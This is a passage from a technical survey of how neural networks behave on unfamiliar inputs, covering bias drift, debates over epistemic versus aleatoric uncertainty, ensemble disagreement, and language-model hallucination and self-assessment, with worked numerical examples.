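Each layer of a network multiplies its input by weights and adds fixed numbers called biases. Kang and colleagues found that training leaves the weights sensitive to only a few directions in the space of features. The features of familiar inputs lie mostly in these directions, but those of unfamiliar inputs align with them less, and multiplying them by the weights therefore gives smaller numbers. The effect grows from layer to layer, until the biases largely determine the output.

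Suppose a classifier learned from 80% dogs and 20% cats, and its last layer computes

logit gap (dog minus cat) = contribution of the features + 1.39

where the bias of 1.39 alone gives "dog" a probability of 80%. A familiar dog contributes +5, for a 99.8% probability of "dog". A familiar cat contributes −5, for a 97% probability of "cat". If a strange photograph of a cat contributes only −0.5, the gap is 0.89 and the classifier answers "dog" with 71%.

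To check the second half of this explanation, Kang and colleagues computed a trained network's output when the features at a late layer are zero, and found it was close to the best constant. They proved a narrower result, that the final bias depends only on the labels of the training examples nearest the class boundary. The bias therefore matches the label frequencies if those examples have the same mix of classes as the whole training set.

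The order in which networks learn may also help to explain the biases. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) proved that, under certain symmetry conditions on the data, deep linear networks with biases learn the best constant answer first. Convolutional networks also learned this answer early, as did people learning a similar task over three days. Early training could thus make the biases reflect the label frequencies, though later training might change the biases.

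Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, had already explained low confidence on unfamiliar images in a similar way. If we ignore the biases, the logit of class i is

‖w_i‖ × ‖z‖ × cos θ_i

where z are the features, w_i are the class's weights and θ_i is the angle between them. Halving the length of z halves every logit, which has the same effect as a temperature of 2. But good accuracy doesn't guarantee this caution. Pearce and colleagues trained digit classifiers with the last layer's weights frozen in various arrangements. All were about 99.5% accurate, but only those with evenly spread weights separated clothing from digits well, as did a classifier whose last layer they trained normally. In their tests on standard image collections, confidence failed to flag unfamiliar images more often because their features overlapped with those of familiar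 images than because of extrapolation.

### A network that abstains by default

If the drift is predictable, designers can choose a loss whose best constant is a safe action. Kang and colleagues tried this with a task that pays +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They trained a network to predict the reward for each action and then took the action with the highest prediction. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for always choosing one class is

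0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

Abstaining always gives a reward of 0, so a network whose predictions drift to these averages will abstain. On CIFAR-10 and three other datasets, the reward-predicting network abstained more often as the images became less familiar. It received about as much reward as a standard classifier on familiar images and increasingly more on unfamiliar ones.

That comparison favours the new method because the standard classifier could not abstain. A fairer comparison would use a classifier that abstains whenever its confidence is below 80%, the point at which answering and abstaining score the same on average. Kang and colleagues included a classifier with a cutoff, but they calibrated it on the unfamiliar images to show the best result it could achieve. They acknowledge that their method is probably not the best available.

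The safe default also depends on the mix of classes. If 90% of the training images were dogs, always answering "dog" would earn 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4) = 0.5 on average. A network whose reward predictions drifted to the average rewards on unfamiliar images would answer "dog" to all of them.

### Inputs that do not follow the pattern

Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. In the first, they altered images of digits in the direction that most increased a classifier's error. The altered digits were less familiar than the originals, but they produced larger features and outputs further from the best constant. The drift toward that constant therefore does not protect against someone who searches for confident mistakes, as Nguyen and colleagues did with their fooling images.

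The second exception arose without such a search, in a network that estimated age from photographs of faces. Its predictions moved towards the best constant when the faces were blurred. But when Kang and colleagues added impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, the network predicted higher ages and moved away from the constant. They suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If so, damage that resembles a useful visual cue can make the network's features grow.

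### How the drift fits with the proof of growing confidence

Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU classifier's confidence approaches 100% as the input grows without limit. Kang and colleagues used images whose pixel values stay in a fixed range, and their proof assumes inputs of length at most 1.

The same network can show both behaviours. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by 10 multiplies every logit by 10. Suppose a familiar photograph gives a gap of 5 between two logits, which means a confidence of 99.3%. A strange image with the same norm gives a gap of 0.5, which means a confidence of 62%. Multiplying the strange image by 10 raises its gap to 5. Multiplying it by 100 raises the gap to 50 and the confidence to almost 100%, but the result is no longer a valid image.

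Even for valid images, the drift is often only partial. Hein and colleagues found that average confidence fell from 99.1% on test images to 46.3% on noise for a digit classifier, and from 75.1% to 61.4% for CIFAR-100. The best constant answer would have a confidence of about 10% for digits and 1% for CIFAR-100. The almost white images they made by clipping scaled noise are a stronger counterexample, because ordinary networks gave nearly all of them more than 95% confidence.

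Many inputs, such as dates and distances, have no fixed range, and a network that predicts a number has no softmax to limit its output. Rocha and colleagues trained networks with one input and 64 hidden units on x² between −3 and 3. Outside that range, the ReLU network continued in a nearly straight line, as expected, while a network of sigmoid units levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Neither network's output moved to the best constant prediction, which is 3, the average of x² over the training range.

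Rocha and colleagues also explain why their GELU networks grew on both sides, although a single unit grows on only one. A GELU unit computes x·Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. A unit with a negative input weight grows on the opposite side, and two opposite units together give

GELU(x) + GELU(−x) = x·(2Φ(x) − 1)

which is close to |x| when x is large in either direction. The trained GELU network reached about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200, where the true value is 40,000. Of 15 such networks with different widths and seeds, 14 grew without limit on both sides. The other had only positive input weights, so its output flattened out on the left.

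Rocha and colleagues conclude that drift and divergence occur in different settings. They point out that softmax outputs can't diverge, that normalisation layers limit the size of the features, and that unfamiliar inputs with many dimensions may leave little more than the biases to determine the output. However, the limit on softmax outputs doesn't explain the drift, because it also allows a confidence of 100%.

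### Label frequencies as a sign of ignorance

The label frequencies in the training data are a reasonable guess for someone who can't see the input, as long as new inputs have the same mix of classes. But a familiar, ambiguous input, such as a blurred animal, can produce the same output as an unfamiliar one, such as a cactus, so the user can't tell which the network was given.

When classes are unequal, a network that falls back on the best constant answer can seem to recognise an unfamiliar input. If 99% of the scans used to train a screening network were healthy, drifting to the label frequencies means it will call a strange scan healthy with 99% confidence. A network trained with squared error gives no sign that an input is unfamiliar. If the average age in its training data is 33, it may give 33 both for an unrecognisable picture and for a clear portrait of a 33-year-old. Rocha and colleagues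 note that such a plausible value arouses less suspicion than a number that is obviously far too large.

Low confidence is a more useful warning when classes are balanced and few familiar inputs are ambiguous. Pearce and colleagues studied image collections of this kind and report that softmax confidence detects unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.99, and that methods designed to measure uncertainty typically add only 0.01 to 0.05. In the labelling experiment by Mukhoti and colleagues, where most of the digits were ambiguous, softmax entropy was a poor guide to what the network had yet to learn.

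### What the data determine depends on the functions allowed

Whether a network ought to be uncertain about an input depends on whether the data determine the answer. Rocha and colleagues argue that this question has no answer until one says which functions might be true. They demonstrate this with the function

f(x, y) = sin(x² + y²)

which they call a radial chirp. Its value depends only on the distance r from the origin, and its waves get closer together as r grows. The training set had 1,200 points from a quarter of a ring, with r between 1 and 2.2. The distant queries had r between 2.2 and 4.

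Let u = x² + y² = r². The training points cover u from 1 to 4.84, and the queries cover u from 4.84 to 16. If we know that the function depends only on u and repeats every 2π (about 6.28), we can answer some queries by subtracting multiples of 2π from u to reach the training range. A query at r = 3 has u = 9, and 9 − 6.28 = 2.72 is within the training range, so the data determine its answer. A query at r = 3.5 has u = 12.25. Subtracting 2π once gives 5.97, which is above the training range, and subtracting it twice gives a negative number, so the data don't determine its answer. By this test, the data determine the answers to 56.3% of the sampled queries.

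| What one assumes about the function | Distant queries the data determine |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| It depends only on x² + y² and repeats every 2π | 56.3% |
| It is the simple formula that fits the data exactly | 100% |

Rocha and colleagues searched through expressions built from a fixed list of operations and recovered the formula, sin(x² + y²). On the 56.3% of queries, the formula's error was about 10⁻¹⁶, which is computer rounding. An ensemble of six networks had an average error of 4.43 on the same queries, although always answering 0 would give an error of at most 1. The networks disagreed with each other by only about a quarter of their error.

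Distance from the training data and ensemble disagreement were both higher, on average, for queries whose answers the data determined. Rocha and colleagues therefore say that these measures rank the queries backwards, which is true for someone who knows that the function repeats. But the ensemble did no better on the determined queries than on the rest, where its error was 4.21, so a warning about its answers was justified for both groups.

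In a second experiment, an assumption helped at new angles but not at new distances. Rocha and colleagues built an ensemble to predict 1/r² and gave it only r, so its answers could not depend on the angle. Its error was 0.049 on familiar inputs and 0.046 at new angles, but 4.88 at new distances, where an ordinary ensemble had an error of 2.42.

For the chirp, the exact model relied much more on assumptions. The training data cover only 0.61 of a period, too little to show that the function repeats. The periodicity came from the sine function, which Rocha and colleagues had put on the list of operations, although they write that this constraint was "supplied by no one". The search also relied on the assumption that a short formula that fits the data stays true outside them. Rocha and colleagues argue that neural networks depend on assumptions just as much, but that these are spread across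 the architecture, the starting weights and the training method, where they are hard to inspect.

When Rocha and colleagues removed the sine function from the list, the search returned a wrong formula without warning. Its mean squared error on the training data was 0.022, compared with about 10⁻³² for the correct formula. An error of 0.022 is a clear sign that the formula is wrong when the data contain no noise, but with noisy measurements it might look like a good fit.

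## 2023 to 2026: disputes over what epistemic uncertainty is

Whether the training data determine an answer depends on which functions one allows, and the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty leaves a similar choice open. In a 2017 paper on computer vision, Kendall and Gal described epistemic uncertainty as "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data", and many researchers now treat "epistemic" and "reducible" as synonyms. But the definition doesn't specify where the data may come from or whether one may also change the model.

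### A division that depends on the model

Structural engineers had discussed this problem much earlier. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatoric otherwise. The same uncertainty can therefore be aleatoric in one model and epistemic in another.

The label matters to engineers because parts that share an unknown condition are more likely to fail together. Suppose a tank has two safety valves, each with a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, both valves fail 1% of the time. But suppose the valves come from one batch, which is equally likely to be perfect or to have a 20% failure rate. Each valve still has a 10% chance of failing, but the chance that both fail is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2%. An engineer who treated uncertainty about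 the batch as independent chance in each valve would underestimate the risk by half.

*Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (Baan, Daheim and colleagues, 2023) argues that the usual division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty confuses where uncertainty comes from with whether it can be reduced. When people label the same text differently, the uncertainty comes from the data, and most researchers would call it irreducible, but clearer instructions to the labellers can reduce it. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) adds that reducibility depends heavily on what one counts as knowledge.

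Researchers also disagree about how to classify the error of a model that is too simple, such as a straight line fitted to a curved relation. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, report that some definitions count this error as aleatoric, because more data can't remove it while the model stays linear, while others count it as epistemic, because a better model would remove it.

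### Objections to mutual information

Researchers also disagree about how to measure epistemic uncertainty when the model and the input are fixed. The usual measure is mutual information, but Wimmer and colleagues object to the values it gives for simple beliefs about a coin.

| Belief about the coin | Total (bits) | Aleatoric part (bits) | Epistemic part (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every chance of heads from 0 to 1 is equally plausible | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
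| It has either two heads or two tails, equally plausible | 1 | 0 | 1 |

One person finds every bias of a coin plausible, while another knows only that the coin has two identical sides. The second person has ruled out all but two possibilities, but their epistemic uncertainty, as measured by mutual information, is more than three times as high. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between the candidate models more than ignorance.

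Mutual information measures how much knowing a coin's true bias would help to predict the next toss. For a coin of unknown bias, it would help only a little, because most biases leave the toss random. For the coin with identical sides, it would make the toss fully predictable. Wimmer and colleagues accept this mathematics and object only to using the result as a measure of ignorance. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) find that such measures can be poor estimates of what researchers say they measure, but can still help in choosing which data to collect.

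Mutual information also changes when a belief shifts without becoming wider. It is 0.039 bits if the plausible chances of heads are spread evenly between 30% and 70%, but 0.068 bits if they are spread evenly between 0% and 40%. Wimmer and colleagues would expect equal values, because both ranges are equally wide.

They have doubts about the aleatoric part too. The 0.72 bits in the table is an average over all possible biases, while the true value for this coin could be anything from 0 to 1 bit. They also question whether the two parts should add up to the total. A learner with no data should arguably have the highest possible total and epistemic uncertainty. If both have a maximum of 1 bit, nothing is left for the aleatoric part, even if the coin really is random.

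Wimmer and colleagues trained ensembles of ten networks and Laplace approximations on growing shares of two image collections. The noise in the images stayed the same, but in three of the four cases the aleatoric estimate fell as the training set grew. When they shrank the images to as little as 3 by 3 pixels, accuracy fell sharply while the epistemic estimate usually stayed low. That result is weaker evidence against the measure, because shrinking the images removed information that no amount of training could restore.

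Kirchhof and colleagues describe a more worrying result by Mucsányi and colleagues, who estimated both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty with twelve methods. For every method, the two estimates ranked the inputs in much the same order, with a rank correlation between 0.8 and 0.999. The aleatoric estimates were also about as good as the epistemic ones at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

### A hidden bit that training never reveals

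Wimmer and colleagues examined the measure by itself. Young proved in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (June 2026) that the measure and the definition contradict each other.

Young's example has two possible inputs, 0 and 1. A fair coin toss permanently fixes a hidden bit J at 0 or 1. Every label at input 1 equals J, while each label at input 0 is a separate coin flip, independent of J. All the training inputs are 0, and the task is to predict the label at input 1.

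Any list of n training labels has probability (1/2)ⁿ under either value of J, so by Bayes' rule the two values remain equally probable after training. At input 1, one candidate model assigns probability 1 to label 0, and the other assigns probability 1 to label 1. Their averaged prediction is 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit, while each candidate's prediction has an entropy of 0. The mutual information is therefore 1 bit, however many training examples there are at other inputs. A single labelled example at input 1 reveals J and reduces the mutual information to 0.

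The measure counts all of this uncertainty as epistemic. But epistemic uncertainty is defined as the part that more training data would remove, and more data would remove none of it here. None of it is aleatoric either, because someone who knew J could predict the label perfectly. Young concludes that no division of uncertainty into these two kinds can satisfy both the measure and the definition.

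The two-weight model from the first section behaves similarly. With the prior used earlier, its answer for (0, 5) has a standard deviation of 5, and further examples at (1, 0) never reduce that. One example at (0, 1) would cut it to about 0.5.

Young therefore divides uncertainty into three kinds:

- Aleatoric uncertainty remains even for someone who knows J.
- Sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty disappears with more examples from the same source.
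- Mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty disappears only with data collected in a different way.

In a noisy version of the example, each label at input 1 has a 10% chance of being the opposite of J. The total uncertainty is still 1 bit, of which 0.47 bits are aleatoric and 0.53 are mechanism-reducible. On average, observing one label at input 1 cuts the mechanism-reducible part to 0.21 bits, and observing a second cuts it to 0.12. Labels at input 0 leave it unchanged.

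The contradiction is exact only if the training data never include input 1. Young proves that even a small share of such inputs eventually removes the uncertainty, but slowly. In the version without noise, if a share η of the training inputs are 1, the uncertainty left after n examples averages (1 − η)ⁿ bits. With one such input in 10,000, the average is 0.61 bits after 5,000 examples and less than 0.01 after 50,000. In theory the old definition works again, but it helps little with only 5,000 examples.

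### More data or different data

A user can't tell from a single figure for epistemic uncertainty whether to collect more of the same data or a different kind. In the earlier example of camels in deserts, thousands more desert photographs may not determine the answer for a camel in a meadow, but a few photographs of camels in meadows could.

The difference also affects how researchers test their methods. If an estimate of epistemic uncertainty falls as the training set grows, they often take this as a sign that the estimate works. Young objects that a correct estimate should not fall if the new data are irrelevant to the query. This objection may apply to Kendall and Gal's depth network, whose epistemic uncertainty about indoor rooms fell after training on more outdoor photographs.

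Young directs the same criticism at active learning, in which a system chooses the examples that people should label. Whether the criticism holds there depends on which examples the system can choose from. If it can request a label at input 1, high mutual information correctly leads it to that example. But if its pool contains only zeros, no label it requests will help with this query.

More data can even raise the measured epistemic uncertainty. Young gives an example with two hidden, independent fair coins and a sensor that reports whether they match. Before the report, knowing how the first coin landed would not help to predict the second, so the mutual information between them is 0. After the report, knowing how the first coin landed would reveal the second, so the mutual information is 1 bit. The total uncertainty about the second coin stays at 1 bit, but all of it moves from the aleatoric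 part to the epistemic part.

Young found the same effect with Gaussian processes. Two candidate priors were identical between −3 and 3, where all the training inputs lay, but differed in amplitude outside that range. For a query at 4, the mutual information between the prediction and the identity of the true candidate rose from 0.0115 nats with 2 training examples to 0.0145 with 32 (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The examples sharpened both candidates' predictions without showing which candidate was right, so the difference between the candidates mattered more. Young's measure covers only uncertainty about which candidate is true. The total entropy can't rise on average as data arrive, so the increase doesn't mean that the data made the prediction worse.

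Young turned this result into a statistical test. If familiar data carry no information about which candidate is true, the measure can't fall on average as the data accumulate, so a clear fall shows that they do carry some. The test detected the fall in all ten runs where the data carried such information and raised no false alarms in the ten where they didn't. A flat curve doesn't prove that more data are useless, because the measure may just be falling slowly. The test also requires knowing all the candidates and their probabilities, which people rarely know outside simulations.

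### The defence that some data would be enough

An obvious reply to Young is that "reducible" always meant reducible in principle, by some data. An example at input 1 is such data, so uncertainty about the hidden bit is epistemic and there is no contradiction.

The older literature supports this reading to some extent. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition allows for reducing uncertainty by refining the model as well as by gathering data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's survey refers to "additional information", and in its example a person resolves uncertainty about a Swahili word by looking it up, which adds a new source rather than more examples of what the person already knew. But the same survey also says that, in a fixed setting, a learner's ignorance depends essentially on how many examples it has seen.

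Young anticipates the reply that the data needed to reduce uncertainty may come from anywhere, and answers that anyone who makes it concedes the main point. The definition then agrees with the measure, but "reducible" no longer implies that a larger training set will help, and one has to name the data that would. Young argues that researchers often rely on the narrower meaning in practice, whatever they would say if asked. For example, some tests check that uncertainty falls as the training set grows, and one evidential method builds this fall into its formula.

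The reply also needs a limit on what counts as data. Precise measurements of a coin's speed and spin might make its landing predictable, and the uncertainty about an ordinary toss would then be epistemic too. Hüllermeier and Waegeman exclude this case by setting aside Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the state of everything. So both the broad and the narrow reading depend on which observations are allowed, and researchers usually don't specify this.

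### Ensembles that agree on a hedge

Young also proved two results about ensembles, whose members' disagreement many people use to estimate epistemic uncertainty. In one, the disagreement vanishes while the true uncertainty stays the same.

This result applies to networks that take a whole data set as input and learn from a long series of tasks. In the hidden-bit example, each task has a new J. The network receives the labels at input 0, predicts the label at input 1, and is then trained on the right answer. Young assumes that the best possible prediction is unique, that the network can represent it, and that training converges to it. The labels at input 0 don't help predict the label at input 1, so the best prediction is always 50%. Every member of the ensemble learns to predict 50%, so their disagreement goes to zero.

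Young tested this with ensembles of eight small networks on the version with 10% noise, where the true epistemic uncertainty is 0.368 nats (the 0.53 bits above). The ensemble's estimate fell from 0.231 nats after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000. If the networks were drawn from the true posterior, about half would predict 10% and half 90%, and the estimate would be correct.

A defender of ensembles can reply that people usually train them on one fixed data set instead. If every input in that set were 0, no member would see a label at input 1, and nothing would push them all towards 50%. The trained networks in Young's experiment also make the best available prediction, and the entropy of that prediction correctly gives the total uncertainty as 1 bit. They fail only at dividing that total into its parts. This does no harm for a single bet on the label, but someone deciding whether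 to pay for an example at input 1 would wrongly conclude that it was worthless.

### Ensembles that measure their starting weights

The other result is closer to an ordinary ensemble, but it covers only linear models. It assumes more weights than training examples, no noise, no penalty on large weights, and gradient descent with very small steps. Each model draws its starting weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation α. The variance of the trained models' answers to a query x is then

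α² × ‖Px‖²

where Px is the part of the query that lies in directions the training inputs do not cover. If the true weights come from a normal prior with standard deviation τ, the exact posterior variance is

τ² × ‖Px‖²

In the two-weight model, the uncovered part of (0, 5) has length 5. With τ = 1, the correct standard deviation is 5. On the same training data, an ensemble with α = 0.1 gives 0.5, and one with α = 10 gives 50.

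Young checked the formula with 60 weights, 20 examples and ensembles of 256 models, for values of α from about 0.03 to 10. The measured variances typically differed from the prediction by about 2%. They matched the true uncertainty only where α equaled τ.

This is a serious problem for anyone who reads the variance as an error bar, but much less of one for someone who uses it to rank queries. The ensemble's variance is wrong by the same factor, (α/τ)², for every query, so the ranking and any AUROC computed from it are exactly right. Young writes that the true epistemic uncertainty appears in neither formula for ensemble disagreement. That claim is too strong in this case, because ‖Px‖² is also the part of the posterior variance that depends on the query and the data.

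One could also set α equal to τ. Young notes that Osband and colleagues had earlier obtained correct posterior samples in a similar way, by drawing the starting weights from the prior and adjusting the training. But either way one has to know τ, and the training data contain no information about the size of the weights in directions the data do not cover. One has to assume that those weights are similar in size to the others, as in MacKay's method for choosing a prior.

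Young places practical ensembles between these two cases, because people stop training early and tune the starting weights. The theorems therefore show that nothing guarantees the size of an ensemble's disagreement. They don't show that ensembles usually fail, and they don't contradict the finding by Ovadia and colleagues that ensembles were the best calibrated on corrupted photographs.

### Errors that every network shares

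In *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026) argue that the errors all the networks share (statistical bias) are part of epistemic uncertainty but are counted in the aleatoric estimate.

They consider networks that predict both a value and the variance of the noise around it. Such a network learns its noise estimate from the gaps between its predictions and the observed outcomes, and a gap looks the same whether it comes from noise or from a poor prediction. On average, the estimate is

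reported noise variance = true noise variance + (true average − predicted average)²

If the true noise variance is 1 and the prediction is off by 2, the network outputs a noise variance of 5. A user would conclude that more data or a better model could not help, but a better model would remove four fifths of that variance.

Jiménez and colleagues show this with a curve that wiggles rapidly on the left, where the data have almost no noise, and is smooth on the right, where the data are very noisy. An ensemble of ten networks smoothed over the wiggles. On the left it estimated far too much noise and little epistemic uncertainty, although its predictions there were clearly wrong.

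They add that a deep ensemble captures only part of the variation between possible networks. Its members are trained on the same data set and differ only in random choices such as the starting weights, so the ensemble misses the variation that would come from drawing another data set of the same size. To measure both kinds of variation, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 data sets from the known curve and trained 10 networks on each. The table compares the variance of these 200 networks' predictions with the epistemic estimates of several methods.

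| Method | 100 training examples | 500 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| 200 networks on 20 data sets (reference) | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Ensemble trained on random resamples of one data set | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.009 |
| Hybrid Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 |

With 100 examples, the deep ensemble's estimate was about a sixth of the reference. Jiménez and colleagues advise treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds and checking for bias separately with held-out data or expert knowledge. The advice suits ensembles and dropout, but their results don't support it for the Laplace method, whose estimate was about a hundred times the reference. They attribute this overestimate to a failure to learn the curve.

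The choice of reference is open to dispute. A Bayesian would ask what remains uncertain given the one data set at hand, and need not care how the answer would vary across data sets that nobody collected. The reference can also miss the same kind of error as the old definition, because all its data sets come from one source. For example, two-weight models trained with a small weight penalty on different sets of examples at (1, 0) all answer 0 for the query (0, 5). The reference variance is therefore zero even if that answer is wrong, and held-out data from the same source would not reveal the error.

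### Uncertainty about weights that changes no prediction

In Young's example, an uncertainty that affects the prediction remains even with unlimited training data. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) studies uncertainty that also remains but does not affect any prediction.

Suppose the true function is max(0, x), which a single ReLU unit can compute with an input weight and an output weight of 1. A network with two units can divide the work between them:

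0.6 × max(0, 0.6x) + 0.8 × max(0, 0.8x) = (0.36 + 0.64) × max(0, x) = max(0, x)

Any other split works too, as long as the two shares add up to 1. The sum of the squared weights is 2 in every case, so a penalty on large weights doesn't favour any split. Even with unlimited data, the posterior stays spread over all the splits and over the swaps of hidden units described earlier.

Rügamer proves these results for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. In experiments with up to 16,384 training examples, the variance of the predictions shrank towards zero while the variance of the weights did not. Mutual information between the weights and the outcome correctly excludes this leftover uncertainty about the weights, because all the remaining weight settings make the same predictions. Counting it as epistemic would raise a network's measured uncertainty merely because it had spare units.

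The result also partly supports ensembles. Rügamer finds that the distribution of an ensemble's members matches the true posterior when the network has exactly as many units as the true function needs and the data are unlimited. If the network has more units than needed, an ensemble can miss some uncertainty about the weights, but not about the function.

Spare weights cause problems for methods that work with the weights directly. Some methods for learning a series of tasks estimate how important each weight was for earlier tasks and restrict changes to the important ones. Rügamer found that the leftover variance distorted these estimates and made the restrictions too tight. Correcting for it helped the network adapt to new tasks.

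## 2022 to 2026: language models asked what their training text does not settle

A language model is a classifier whose input is text and whose classes are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that might come next. Softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again with the same weights. The model computes these probabilities for any text, including a question about someone who is not mentioned in its training data, so the program can always produce an answer.

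In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large model with public weights, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Researchers call plausible false statements like these hallucinations.

### Wording, the world and the model

Repeated runs of a language model can give different answers, but they do not form an ensemble. Every run uses the same weights and therefore the same probabilities, and only the random draws differ, so the mutual information is zero, as it is for any single network. The spread of the answers reflects the entropy of one model's prediction, which can have several causes.

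Part of the entropy may come from wording. If a model names the first US president as "Washington" half the time and "George Washington" the other half, the entropy is 1 bit, although both answers state the same fact. For this reason, Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, warn against reading token probabilities as confidence in facts. They cite old models that predicted each word from the previous two, and whose token probabilities were calibrated even though their text was mostly gibberish. Semantic entropy groups the sampled answers by meaning before computing the entropy, which gives 0 bits in the president example.

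Answers can also vary because of the world. "Name a city in France", for instance, has many right answers.

Uncertainty about the model concerns the answers that other weights would give if they fit the training text equally well. Repeatedly sampling one model may not produce those answers. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 every time. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that first spells the word out letter by letter, correctly answered 1. An error bar based on the range of DeepSeek-V3's answers would therefore have excluded the correct answer.

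### Training a model to predict whether it has the answer

A language model can output "I don't know", unlike a classifier whose only outputs are "cat" and "dog". But training determines how probable those words are after each question, as it does for any other words, so their probability after an unfamiliar question is also an extrapolation.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied how well such self-assessment carries over to new subjects, using models with 800 million to 52 billion weights. In one set of tests, they showed a model a question with an answer it had produced earlier, and asked whether the answer was true. The largest model's answers were right far more often when it rated them more than 50% likely to be true. On short-answer tasks, showing the model five of its answers before asking about one of them also improved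 its ratings.

They then trained each model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. For each question in TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia, they drew 30 answers from the model. If 20 were right, they made 20 training examples labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". They added an extra output to the network and trained the whole network to predict these labels. The loss for this question is lowest when the network gives "I know" a probability of 67%, the share of right answers.

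The labels also count lucky guesses. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking a model to name a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picked numbers at random would be right about three quarters of the time, so its label would suggest that it mostly knew the answer.

The table compares the 52-billion-weight model's results after training on trivia alone and after training on trivia, arithmetic, story endings and Python. AUROC measures how well the predictions rank questions the model usually gets right above the others. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predictions, so lower is better. Always predicting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

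| Test questions | AUROC, trivia only | Brier, trivia only | AUROC, four subjects | Brier, four subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Last word of a story | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, the model ranked arithmetic questions very well by how likely it was to answer them correctly, but the percentages it gave were poor. On story endings, its predictions were worse than a constant 50% because they were low for nearly every question. On school mathematics problems, which neither training set included, the model trained on trivia was mostly underconfident and the one trained on four subjects was overconfident. A user with questions on another subject could not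 have known in advance whether the percentages would be too high or too low.

Useful information in the text did change the predictions. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model estimated an 18% chance that it would answer correctly. The estimate rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question. Bad hints for mathematics problems partly misled the model.

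A model could predict its own results well by learning which questions are hard for all models. To check for this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability that had learned from different text. Each model predicted its own results slightly better than the other's, so it had learned something about itself.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala proved that a base model cannot avoid making false statements about some facts, which makes better self-assessment more important. A base model is a language model that has completed only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token in a large body of text.

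The proof concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which follow no rule that a model could learn. Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them are each the only statement about that person. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that none of the others is about the same person. The next statement from the same source should therefore have a roughly 20% chance of being about someone new. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing.

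A base model that reproduces the statistics of its training text will also make about 20% of its birthday statements about new people. It can only guess their birthdays, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so almost all of these statements are false, even if the training text contains no errors.

Kalai and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to models that answer questions and to training text that sometimes says "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

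error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6·ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose question is answered only once, m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays, m is 364. With s = 20%, N = 100 million and δ = 0, the error rate is at least 18.0%. With a million examples the bound falls to 7.7%, and with 100,000 it is below zero and implies nothing. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is close to s, so for large N the bound can't be improved much.

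The miscalibration δ is calculated from all answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/m. It is the absolute difference between their combined share of the model's output and their combined share of the training text. If the two shares differ, rescaling these probabilities would lower the training loss, so ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero.

So a calibrated base model need not be overconfident about a new person's birthday. It may give every date a probability of about 0.3%. But the program draws one date and prints it without the percentage, so a user who reads "15 June" can't tell that the model gave every other date about the same probability.

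The bound does not apply to every false statement. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a base model to get arithmetic wrong or to invent facts that the training text repeats. Titles of published papers usually appear many times, so invented references need another explanation, such as the model having too few weights to store all the titles. *Innovation* (2026) adds that one version of the 2024 bound becomes uninformative if the training text is too large relative to the number of statements it leaves out, though a further assumption about the probabilities of those statements avoids this.

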